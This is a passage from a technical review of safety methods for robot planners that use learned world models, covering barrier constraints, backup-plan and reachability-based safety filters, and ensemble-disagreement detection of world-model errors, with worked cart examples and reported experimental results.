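This works only if the approximation is accurate. Younger limits how strongly each network layer can amplify a change in its input and uses smooth activation functions. Together these guarantee that the approximation error for a change $\Delta$ is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ depends on the network, so halving the change cuts the bound to a quarter.

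The simplified problem may have no solution, so the solver can violate the barrier condition by some amount, called slack, with a penalty of 100 per unit. As with other penalties, reward can outweigh this one if its weight is too low. But it applies only to the slack, and once the weight is high enough, a solution with zero slack solves the constrained problem locally. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. If the solver settles on a plan that still uses slack, there is probably no safe plan nearby in the model. By contrast, when a sampler finds no safe plan, it is unclear whether none exists or the sampler drew too few samples.

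Nath and colleagues also put hard constraints into a gradient-based planner. They test versions that keep the constraints but drop the tubes around the predicted states, which separates the effect of the constraints from the effect of allowing for model error.

### Younger's comparison with sampling

Younger tested the planner on two simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The world models learned only from recorded data and took distance readings and motion signals as input rather than images. Each episode ended at the first violation or after 1,000 steps. Because successive convex programming finds only the best plan near its starting point, the main version of the planner starts from a short MPPI search with 512 sequences per round. The competing MPPI and CEM planners used the same barrier condition and ranked unsafe plans below safe ones. They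 drew 65,536 sequences per round so that their planning took about as long as Younger's.

| Planner | Episodes with a violation | Advantage of convex programming with a sampled start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex programming, sampled start | 21% | – |
| MPPI | 25% | 3.8 points (−1.5 to 9.0) |
| CEM | 25% | 3.3 points (−1.7 to 8.4) |
| Convex programming, started from its previous plan | 58% | 36.7 points (28.8 to 43.8) |

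The advantage over the samplers is not statistically significant, and it appears only with world models trained under one smoothness limit. Over all six models with a ten-step horizon, the solver's violation rate was 0.1 points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than CEM's. So there is no good evidence that the hard constraint made the robot safer than ranking did. The sampled start clearly helped, since without it the solver often returned an unsafe plan.

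Sampling more sequences did not make the samplers safer either. On the easier task, with 128 times as many sequences, MPPI's violation rate went from 23% to 24% and CEM's from 18% to 26%. Having too few candidate plans apparently did not cause most of the violations.

Convex programming earned more reward than MPPI and CEM with longer plans. With 20 steps its return was 0.65 higher than MPPI's and 0.93 higher than CEM's, and with 30 steps it was 1.13 and 0.98 higher. But each horizon had its own world model, and at 20 steps samplers with only 512 sequences earned about as much in far less time. Convex programming took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step for ten-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for longer ones, which is too slow for a robot that must react quickly. The robot had only two controls, which favours sampling, so a robot arm with many joints could give a different result.

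### Choosing a method

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. A penalty suits energy use, wear or a slightly uncomfortable swerve, which a designer is willing to trade against other goals. A cost budget suits harm that is acceptable at a known rate, such as skidding on a test track, but neither a penalty nor a cost budget suits a collision with a person.

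For a strict requirement, ranking sampled plans is the sensible starting point. It works with classifiers whose output jumps at the boundary, and in Younger's tests searching 512 sequences took 0.03 seconds. Optimisation with a hard constraint makes more sense when random plans are rarely safe, as with long horizons or many joints, but it requires smooth networks and enough time for the robot to compute. Younger's results suggest starting the optimisation from a sampled plan.

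### Violations after a warning

In Younger's tests, 93 to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that already broke the barrier condition in the model. The planner had found no plan that met the condition, and it executed the best one it had because it had no fallback. Younger proposes handing control to a backup controller when this happens.

Violations are much more likely after a warning, but still rare. With convex programming from a sampled start, a violation occurred within ten steps for about 3% of the plans that did not meet the condition, compared with about 0.04% of the plans that did. A robot that stopped at every warning would therefore usually stop unnecessarily, and if it was already moving too fast, stopping might not prevent the collision.

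## Filtering plans with backup policies and reachability

A backup controller that takes over only when Younger's planner can no longer find a safe plan may start too late. A safety filter can act earlier by accepting a proposed action only if the robot will still have a safe way out afterwards. The filter does not depend on how the planner works, so the same filter can check actions from a search such as CEM, a trained policy or a person with a joystick.

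### Accepting an action only if a backup plan exists

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed the predictive safety filter. It searches for a backup plan of $N$ steps that starts as close as possible to the proposed action $a_{\text{plan}}$:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{plan}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, a_i), \quad x_i \notin \mathcal F, \quad x_N \in \mathcal T .$$

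Here $x$ is the robot's state, $f$ the model, and $\mathcal T$ the terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged, so $a_0 = a_{\text{plan}}$. Otherwise, $a_0$ is the nearest action that can begin one.

The search may fail at one step even though it succeeded at the step before, so the filter needs a rule for that case.

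1. Search for a backup plan of $N$ steps. If there is one, execute its first action.
2. If there is none, search again with one step fewer. The rest of the previous backup plan is always a solution to this shorter problem.
3. Keep shortening the plan for as long as the full search fails.
4. When no steps remain, the robot is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

If the model is exact and the first search succeeds, the robot always has a safe plan to follow. When the model is inexact, Wabersich and Zeilinger leave room for error by tightening the constraints progressively along the plan.

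One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the motor can simply switch off. The filter let the pendulum rise only if it could find a way to bring it back down within 20 steps. With the filter, the algorithm got the pendulum upright after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits, which it did break when run without the filter. Searching for a new backup plan at every step is much harder, though, when the model predicts images of a cluttered table instead of the two numbers that describe a pendulum's state.

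### Why the backup must itself be safe

The terminal set keeps a backup plan from ending just before a crash, provided that the set contains no failures and is invariant under the backup policy, so the policy never takes the robot out of it. For a vehicle on an empty road, the set could be all states in which the vehicle is stationary. The simulated car in the earlier example always drives at 1 m/s, so it would need a different set, such as a clear circle with a radius of 0.8 m that it can drive around forever.

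Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup policy, started there, avoids the failure set for $H$ steps and ends in $\mathcal T$. They prove that following the backup policy from a recoverable state keeps the robot recoverable. Suppose the policy takes the robot through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_H$, with $x_H$ in $\mathcal T$. After one step, the robot is at $x_1$, and the rest of its path is unchanged except for a new final state, $x_{H+1}$. Since $\mathcal T$ is invariant, $x_{H+1}$ is also in $\mathcal T$, so $x_1$ is recoverable too. The same argument applies to every later step.

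The proof fails if the backup is unsafe in some part of $\mathcal T$. Stopping is the usual backup, but in Kim and colleagues' simulation with the hot plate, a vehicle that stops on the plate burns. A robot that stops in the path of a moving one is also unsafe. An engineer who chooses braking as the backup must therefore check that standing still is safe wherever the robot may come to rest.

### When the backup gets in the way of the task

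Many filters use one fixed backup, such as full braking, because a single simulated run is enough to check it. But the backup doesn't account for the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that halts in front of an obstacle when it could have driven round it. If the planner proposes the same route again, the filter stops the robot again.

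Their method still uses the fixed backup to decide which states are recoverable. But when it rejects an action, a second planner looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence that visits only recoverable states. The robot uses the fixed backup only if this search finds nothing. They compared the two versions on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The fixed backup led to an average of 90 interventions per episode, and the planned one to 21. (The paper's text gives 124 and 25, which its results for the separate tasks do not bear out.)

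The difference was largest in a task with two rotating walls around the goal, each with a small gap. When the robot approached the first gap, the fixed backup pushed it away, and by the end of training most runs never got past the first wall. With planned recovery, interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode and the robot reached the goal. The extra search took 0.4 seconds per step, which is too slow for many robots, though the code was unoptimised. Both versions assume a perfect model with no randomness.

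### The reachability recursion

A fixed backup can also make the filter too strict. If braking will not avoid an obstacle but swerving will, a filter that simulates only braking rejects the state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers every possible way of acting. It computes the safety value function, the worst margin that remains under the safest actions:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t).$$

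Nobody can try every infinite sequence of actions, but the definition splits into the present and the future. The worst margin over all time is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin from the next step onwards. The robot's action cannot change the margin now. It does decide the next state, and the best it can achieve from there is, by definition, the value of that state. Therefore

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{a} V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

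A negative $V$ means the state is a failure or is unrecoverable. The recursion also gives the best possible backup policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest-value next state.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is at distance $d$ from a wall, with a speed $v$ between 0 and 2. In each step, the controller first changes the speed by at most 1, and then the cart moves forward by the new speed. The cart must stay at least 0.5 from the wall, so the margin is $\ell = d - 0.5$.

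At $d=1$ and $v=2$, the margin is $0.5$ and the cart has hit nothing. The hardest braking reduces the speed to 1, which takes the cart to $d=0$, where the margin is $-0.5$. The cart can stop there, so things get no worse. Any other action takes it further into the wall. The value is therefore

$$V(1,2) = \min\{0.5,\; -0.5\} = -0.5 .$$

The same calculation gives the other values.

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
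|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Now suppose the cart is at $d=3$ with speed 2, and the planner proposes to hold that speed. This would take the cart to $d=1$ with speed 2, a state with value $-0.5$, so the filter rejects the action. Braking would take it to $d=2$ with speed 1, a state with value $1.5$, so the filter brakes instead. A one-step check of the margin alone would have accepted holding speed, because the margin at $d=1$ is still positive.

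### The discounted form

We can compute $V$ in a table for the cart, and a fine grid still works for a system with three or four variables. A latent state is far too large for a grid. Nakamura and colleagues use a latent state of 544 numbers for their simulated car, and a grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{544}$ cells, so they train a neural network to approximate $V$ instead.

Training on the plain recursion is risky because the recursion has more than one solution. If the margin is never below $-100$, then $V = -100$ everywhere satisfies it, since the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $-100$ is always $-100$. By that solution every state is doomed. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted form, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

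$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{a} V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z,a)\big) \Big\}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1 .$$

(If the model's predictions are random, the average over next states replaces the single prediction.) Each update now multiplies the error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, that solution approaches the true safety value.

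Discounting gives distant failures less weight, so a discount factor that is too low makes unrecoverable states look safe. Suppose the margin is $+m$ until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps away, and $-m$ from then on. The discounted value is $m(1 - 2\gamma^n)$, which is negative only when $\gamma^n$ exceeds one half. The filter therefore detects an unavoidable failure up to 6 steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 138 steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.995$.

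### Learning the value and the fallback inside a world model

Nakamura and colleagues do all of this training in the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to fail while it learns. They train two networks together. The critic $Q(z,a)$ estimates the safety value after action $a$, and the fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}(z)$ chooses the action with the critic's highest estimate.

1. Encode an observation picked at random from the recorded data. This makes the starting point a latent state that a real scene can produce.
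2. Let the fallback policy act in the world model for a few steps, at most 25 for the car, before the predictions drift too far.
3. Compute the margin of each latent state with the failure classifier, and train the critic towards the right-hand side of the discounted recursion.
4. Adjust the fallback policy towards actions that the critic rates higher, and repeat.

At run time, the filter predicts one step ahead with the proposed action and executes

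$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z, a_{\text{plan}})\big) > \epsilon, \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ can be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real arm, to allow for errors in the learned value and for delays.

The first test used the car and the round obstacle, where the exact answer is available for comparison. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter received camera images and the car's heading, while a comparison filter received the car's true position and the true equations of motion. The image-based filter classified states as safe or unsafe almost as well as the comparison filter, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false positives) of 0.984 against 0.987. Its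 fallback policy avoided a crash from 240 of the 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, and the comparison filter's policy did so from 246.

The world model's training data limit which escape maneuvers the filter can account for. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on driving straight and turning left, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

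### Falling blocks and spilled sweets

In the second task, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. In one 28-step recording, the failure classifier detected a violation only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Dreamer produced the arm's own policy, using a reward that penalized toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared this policy with two filtered versions of it. One used their filter, and the other used SQRL, an older method that learns the risk of a future violation and overrides any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. Both filters used the same world model and classifier.

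| Method, 50 runs each | Success | Violation | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer with penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold barely improved safety and kept the robot from finishing most runs. The latent safety filter had fewer violations and finished every run. But it still toppled a block in one run out of five, and 50 runs are too few to be sure the drop from 18 violations to 10 is real.

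The hardware test used the open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. People labelled the images that showed a spill. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a policy that fails reliably, so they recorded demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. Without the filter, the resulting policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

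This comparison counted spills but not completed lifts, so it doesn't show whether the weak policy could still complete lifts with the filter on. A later experiment with the same kind of bag, described below, suggests that it often could not.

The filter also worked on bags of other colours and in front of a different background. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones but that the world model mispredicted how they would move. *Detecting when the world model is wrong* is a separate subject. *When World Models Lie* (2026) and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) both build on this type of filter.

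### Filters that intervene too late

Nakamura and colleagues' filter acts only at the last moment, which they list as a limitation. The late intervention is deliberate because it interferes least with the task, but it leaves no margin for delays.

In the cart example, a delay can matter even with a perfect value function. Suppose the filter checks the value of the current state instead of the next one. At $d=3$ and speed 2, that value is $1.5$, so the filter lets the planner hold its speed. One step later the cart is at $d=1$ with speed 2, and the best fallback cannot save it. The usual theory assumes that the filter checks the value continuously and switches exactly when it reaches zero, but a real controller updates at intervals, so the robot can cross the boundary before the next update.

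Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, moves the boundary outwards by exactly one update interval. The method treats the unrecoverable states as a new failure set and finds every state from which the worst possible action and disturbance could reach that set within one interval. The filter takes over in all of them. In steps like the cart's, and without disturbances, the expanded value is

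$$V_{\Delta}(z) = \min\Big\{ V(z),\; \min_{a} V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum replaces the maximum in the ordinary recursion because the planner is in control during the interval and could take any action. At $d=3$ and speed 2, the expanded value is $-0.5$, so the filter brakes in time. At $d=2$ and speed 1, it is $-1.5$ because the planner could accelerate, so the filter takes over even if the planner proposes to hold its speed, which would be safe. Checking only the proposed action avoids this unnecessary intervention but requires an accurate prediction for that action.

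Borquez tested the expansion in simulation with a car that drives at 0.3 m/s among four obstacles. The test deliberately used a nominal controller that ignored the obstacles, and the filters had an exact model of the car.

| Time between updates | Safe runs of 100, ordinary boundary | Safe runs of 100, expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

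Late switching thus caused most of the collisions, but a third of the runs still failed at the shortest interval. Borquez explains that the underlying value function assumes a fallback that can change its steering at any instant, while the simulated car had to hold each command until the next update. The remaining violations were shallow, with a median depth of 6 to 16 mm. Borquez computed the values on a grid with 20 mm spacing, so rounding may have contributed. The expansion performed better at longer intervals, probably because the worst-case boundary is then further out than this controller needed.

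World-model planners can have long intervals between checks. A filter applied after Maes and colleagues' planner, for example, would have to either check the predicted states for all 25 actions in advance or treat the whole plan as one interval, which would make it very conservative.

Poor perception can also delay a filter, and moving the boundary does not fix that. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) trained latent filters for a Unitree G1, a 1.3 m tall humanoid robot, walking to a target past one or two bins. The filters corrected the robot's walking speed and direction, not its individual joints. Each used a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. In one simulated run with two bins, the camera-only filter steered the robot away only when it was very close to a bin.

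| Sensors | Runs with a collision, simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The fine-tuning used 157 recordings of a person steering the real robot by remote control. All the filters had learned to treat coming within 1 m of an obstacle as a failure. In simulation, the closest approach still averaged 0.84 m with both sensors and 0.69 m with the camera alone, so the robot often entered the region the filter was supposed to keep it out of.

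Li also compared two ways of checking a proposed action. One uses the critic's estimate $Q(z, a_{\text{plan}})$ directly, and the other predicts the next latent state with a world model and evaluates that state. In simulation, using the world model lowered the collision rate by 3 percentage points with the camera and raised it by 3 points with the LiDAR. For a filter that looks one step ahead, a world model seems to add little to a critic trained on the same experience.

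### Switching or correcting

A switching filter either passes the planner's action unchanged or replaces it entirely with the fallback's action. The fallback maximizes the safety value without accounting for the task, so it often departs further from the planner's action than safety requires.

Suppose the cart is at $d=2$ with speed 1 and the planner always proposes to go as fast as possible. Accelerating to speed 2 would take the cart to the wall, so the filter switches to the safest action and stops the cart. In the next step the planner proposes speed 1, which is safe, and the cart moves to $d=1$, where the filter stops it again. The cart stops and starts, although it could have rolled forward slowly the whole time.

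A smooth filter looks for the smallest change that keeps the robot safe enough. It uses the safety value as a barrier function, with the same kind of condition that Younger imposes on a whole plan:

$$\min_a \; \lVert a - a_{\text{plan}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad V\big(\mathrm{pred}(z,a)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\, V(z) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value may fall by at most half per step. At $d=2$ and speed 1 the value is $1.5$, so the next state needs a value of at least $0.75$. The fastest speed that allows this is $0.75$, and in the step after that it is $0.375$. The cart keeps slowing down as it approaches the limit of 0.5 and never crosses it.

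A true safety value function meets the requirements for a barrier function wherever it is positive, because the safest action never lowers it. It also accounts for whether the robot can still stop, which Younger's distance-based barrier does not.

### Why learned safety values make poor barriers

Learned values are less suitable. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) attribute this to two parts of the training.

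The first is the classifier that supplies the margin, because its score hardly depends on how far a safe state is from failure. If the cart's margin were $+1$ at every safe distance and $-1$ otherwise, the value would be $+1$ at every recoverable state. At $d=2$ and speed 1, stopping fully and holding speed would have the same value, and the barrier condition would permit both. The value would drop only for actions that make a crash unavoidable, so the smooth filter would not slow the cart any earlier.

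They support this with a bound. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the margin function, $L_V$ that of the discounted value, and $L_f$ the most by which one step of the dynamics can enlarge the difference between two states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{ 1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f} \Big\}.$$

A gentler margin therefore guarantees a gentler value. The bound does not prove that a steep margin must produce a steep value, although the cart shows that it can. The condition is also strict. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.995$, which requires $L_f$ to be below about 1.005, and a block that is about to tip will violate that. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space and use the result as motivation.

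The second problem is the critic's training data. The original method trains the critic on what the fallback policy does, and a cautious fallback may never grasp the bag. A smooth filter then uses the critic to evaluate actions close to the planner's, such as dragging the bag along the table, which are rare in that data. It has to compare thousands of these actions, while a switching filter only needs the critic's score for an action to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

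### A smoother margin and mixed training data

To smooth the margin, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues change the classifier's loss but keep the same labels of safe and failed:

$$L = \lambda_1 \Big( \mathbb E_{\text{fail}}[\ell(z)] - \mathbb E_{\text{safe}}[\ell(z)] \Big) + \lambda_2\, \mathbb E\Big[ \big( \lVert \nabla \ell(\tilde z) \rVert - \beta \big)^2 \Big] + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sign}} .$$

The first term pushes the scores of safe and failed states apart. The second, called a gradient penalty, keeps the slope near a small target $\beta$ at points $\tilde z$ on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, so the score changes gradually from one to the other. Adding a constant to every score would not change either term, so the third term uses the old classification loss to place the zero score at the edge of the failure set.

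To fix the data, they used the task policy in about half of the imagined rollouts and the fallback policy in the other half. At run time, the filter samples up to 7,600 actions around both policies, discards those that violate the barrier condition, and executes the one closest to the task policy's action. If none remains, it uses the fallback policy. The critic rates all 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the outcomes with the world model instead took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions and ran out of memory at 50.

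In a simulation with a car and two round obstacles, the gradient penalty cut the margin's largest jump between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy. Without a filter, the car avoided the obstacles in 41 of 100 runs.

| Filter | Margin | Average size of a correction | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Classifier | 1.5 | 97% |
| Barrier | Classifier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Switching | Smoothed | 2.0 | 100% |
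| Barrier | Smoothed | 1.1 | 100% |

The paper reports that the barrier filter makes corrections 45% smaller than the switching filter with a smoothed margin (the last two rows). Smoothing the margin made the switching filter's corrections larger, so the reduction is smaller, 27%, when compared with the original switching filter in the first row.

The difference was much clearer on a real arm with the open bag of sweets. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and each filter ran 20 times from each of three starting positions.

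| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smoothed margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase the rate of successful lifts, because the episodes that would have ended in spills were left incomplete instead. The barrier filter with a classifier margin did no better, which supports the argument about flat values. With the smoothed margin, the barrier filter steered the gripper towards a safe grasp and succeeded in all 20 runs from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled.

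A separate test supports training the critic on the mixed data. The arm replayed an unsafe diagonal lift ten times with each filter. When the barrier filter used a critic trained only on the fallback's behaviour, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of the trials.

From the third starting position, the best filter still stalled in 12 of 20 runs. It had guided the arm into positions missing from the task policy's demonstrations, and the policy could not continue from them. A planner that searches for new actions might do better, since it can plan from wherever the filter leaves the arm, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues did not test one. They also trained their critic on the behaviour of one task policy, so an engineer who replaces that policy or changes the planner's goal may have to retrain the filter. Having to retrain it would reduce the independence that made filtering attractive.

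## Detecting when the world model is wrong

Latent safety filters use the world model's predictions to learn which states are safe, so a mistake in the model leads to a mistake in the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a Dubins car, the kind of constant-speed car used in the earlier examples. The car has to avoid a round region and a rectangular one, but the training data never show it entering the rectangle. The model predicts that a car driving into the rectangle will jump out to a safe position. A filter trained on that prediction wrongly learns that driving into the rectangle is safe.

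The cart and the wall from the previous section show how such an error spreads. At distance 1 and speed 2, the cart cannot avoid crossing its limit, and the correct safety value is −0.5. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that braking there takes the cart to distance 2 at speed 0, where the value is 1.5. The recursion then gives

$$V(1,2) = \min\{0.5,\; 1.5\} = 0.5 .$$

The cart is now at distance 3 with speed 2, and the planner proposes to hold that speed. The model correctly predicts that this leads to distance 1 at speed 2, but the filter accepts the action because that state now has a positive value. One step later the fallback policy brakes, but the cart still crosses the limit. A single favourable error is enough to cause this failure, because the recursion uses the action with the best predicted value, just as a search selects the plan with the best predicted score.

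Four kinds of signal can reveal such errors.

| Signal | What it measures | Available | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | The spread between several models' predictions | Before the action | All the models make the same mistake |
| Value consistency | How far the safety estimate drops after the next observation | After the action | The critic is wrong in the same way before and after |
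| Prediction error | The distance between the predicted and the observed latent state | After the action | Errors that the robot has not yet met |
| Plausibility | How far a prediction lies from any realistic next state | Before the action | Predictions that are realistic but wrong |

### Treating disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, uses disagreement within an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car). Each network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random parameters, so they should make similar predictions where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are missing.

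Each network $i$ returns a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$, which describes how random it expects the outcome to be. The disagreement between $K$ networks is

$$u = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log D_{ii}, \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\top}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big)}{\sqrt{\det(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)}} .$$

If two networks predict positions 10 cm apart, each with a random spread of 10 cm, $u$ is 0.12 because the predictions overlap heavily. Reducing each spread to 2 cm raises $u$ to 0.69. The measure therefore separates missing knowledge from randomness that more data would not remove. However, $u$ is zero if both networks predict the same wrong position with the same spread.

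UNISafe adds $u$ to the latent state and changes the margin function to

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\big\}, \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

An action counts as a failure, like a collision, if the networks disagree on it by more than $u_{\max}$. The rest of the training stays the same, so the filter also learns to avoid states from which every action leads either to a known failure or to disagreement above this threshold.

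To set $u_{\max}$, the researchers use conformal prediction on whole trajectories, since the steps within one trajectory are not exchangeable. In a simulated block task, they find the level that 95% of the steps stay below in each of 100 held-out trajectories, then set $u_{\max}$ to the 96th lowest of these 100 levels. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps flagged. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee how many real errors the threshold catches, because the calibration data contain no examples labelled as out-of-distribution.

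In a test where the car's training data never entered the failure set, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but raising its threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%. A detector that checked only whether the predicted latent state was unusual recognised 56%, because when the model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to safety, the predicted state is ordinary.

### What UNISafe gained and what it cost

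Another test with the car used data from 1,000 expert runs that avoided the obstacle and a varying number of random runs. With 10 random runs, UNISafe classified states with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary latent filter. With 500 random runs, both reached 0.97. Disagreement is therefore most useful when examples of failure are scarce. The researchers also gave UNISafe some help in the car test by using the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty outside the arena, where driving was safe but unfamiliar.

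In the block task, a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each combination from 1,000 starting positions. One task policy was trained with Dreamer and the other by imitating 200 safe demonstrations.

| Task policy and filter | Success | Violation | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, no filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
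| Dreamer, ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Dreamer, UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, no filter | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation, ordinary latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation, UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The ordinary filter made the imitation policy less safe, presumably because its fallback actions relied on wrong predictions. UNISafe cut violations by half or more with both policies, but more than a quarter of the imitation policy's episodes ended incomplete. UNISafe also overrode Dreamer on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter.

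A real robot arm then played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter, despite the ordinary filter's stricter threshold. Because every recorded sequence had ended in failure, the test could not measure how often UNISafe would interfere with sequences that would have left the tower standing.

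If the networks disagree about the fallback action as well, UNISafe halts the robot and calls for help. In the Jenga task, changing the target block's colour did not trigger this rule, but images that differed strongly from the training data did.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

UNISafe relies on disagreement being high where predictions are bad. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* for the type of recurrent world model that Dreamer uses. They trained models on images of four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. They did five training runs per task, each with an ensemble of five predictors. For every run, they picked the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest. From each state, they rolled out 50 steps in the model, executed the same actions in the simulator, and compared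 the body's positions.

When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, even as the gap between predicted and true positions kept growing. This error also accumulated from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low and flat.

Berger and colleagues' explanation for the mismatch between disagreement and error is that the rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. There the networks agree about what follows from the predicted state, but the real body is in a different state. By contrast, when an ensemble trained on physical measurements started from an unfamiliar state in a comparable task, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose with the error. Berger and colleagues saw the drift in two-dimensional projections of the latent space and call this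 evidence qualitative, but the mismatch itself does not depend on the projections.

The drift also made the models too optimistic about reward, probably because a trained agent's most familiar states are the ones where it performs well. A safety filter could be too optimistic about safety for the same reason. If most of the data show safe behaviour, a rollout that drifts towards familiar states will also drift towards safe ones, much as the predicted car jumped out of the rectangle.

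UNISafe has some protection because its safety value keeps the worst margin along a rollout. If disagreement exceeds the threshold on the first step outside familiar states, the rollout counts as a failure whatever happens later. But if disagreement stays just below the threshold on that step, later steps are unlikely to exceed it, and UNISafe trains on rollouts of up to 30 steps in the block task. Disagreement is more reliable for a single step from a fresh observation, which is how UNISafe uses it at run time. Berger and colleagues tested only Dreamer-type models and no safety filters, so it is unknown whether models such as DINO-WM drift in the same way.

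### Adaptive conformal inference

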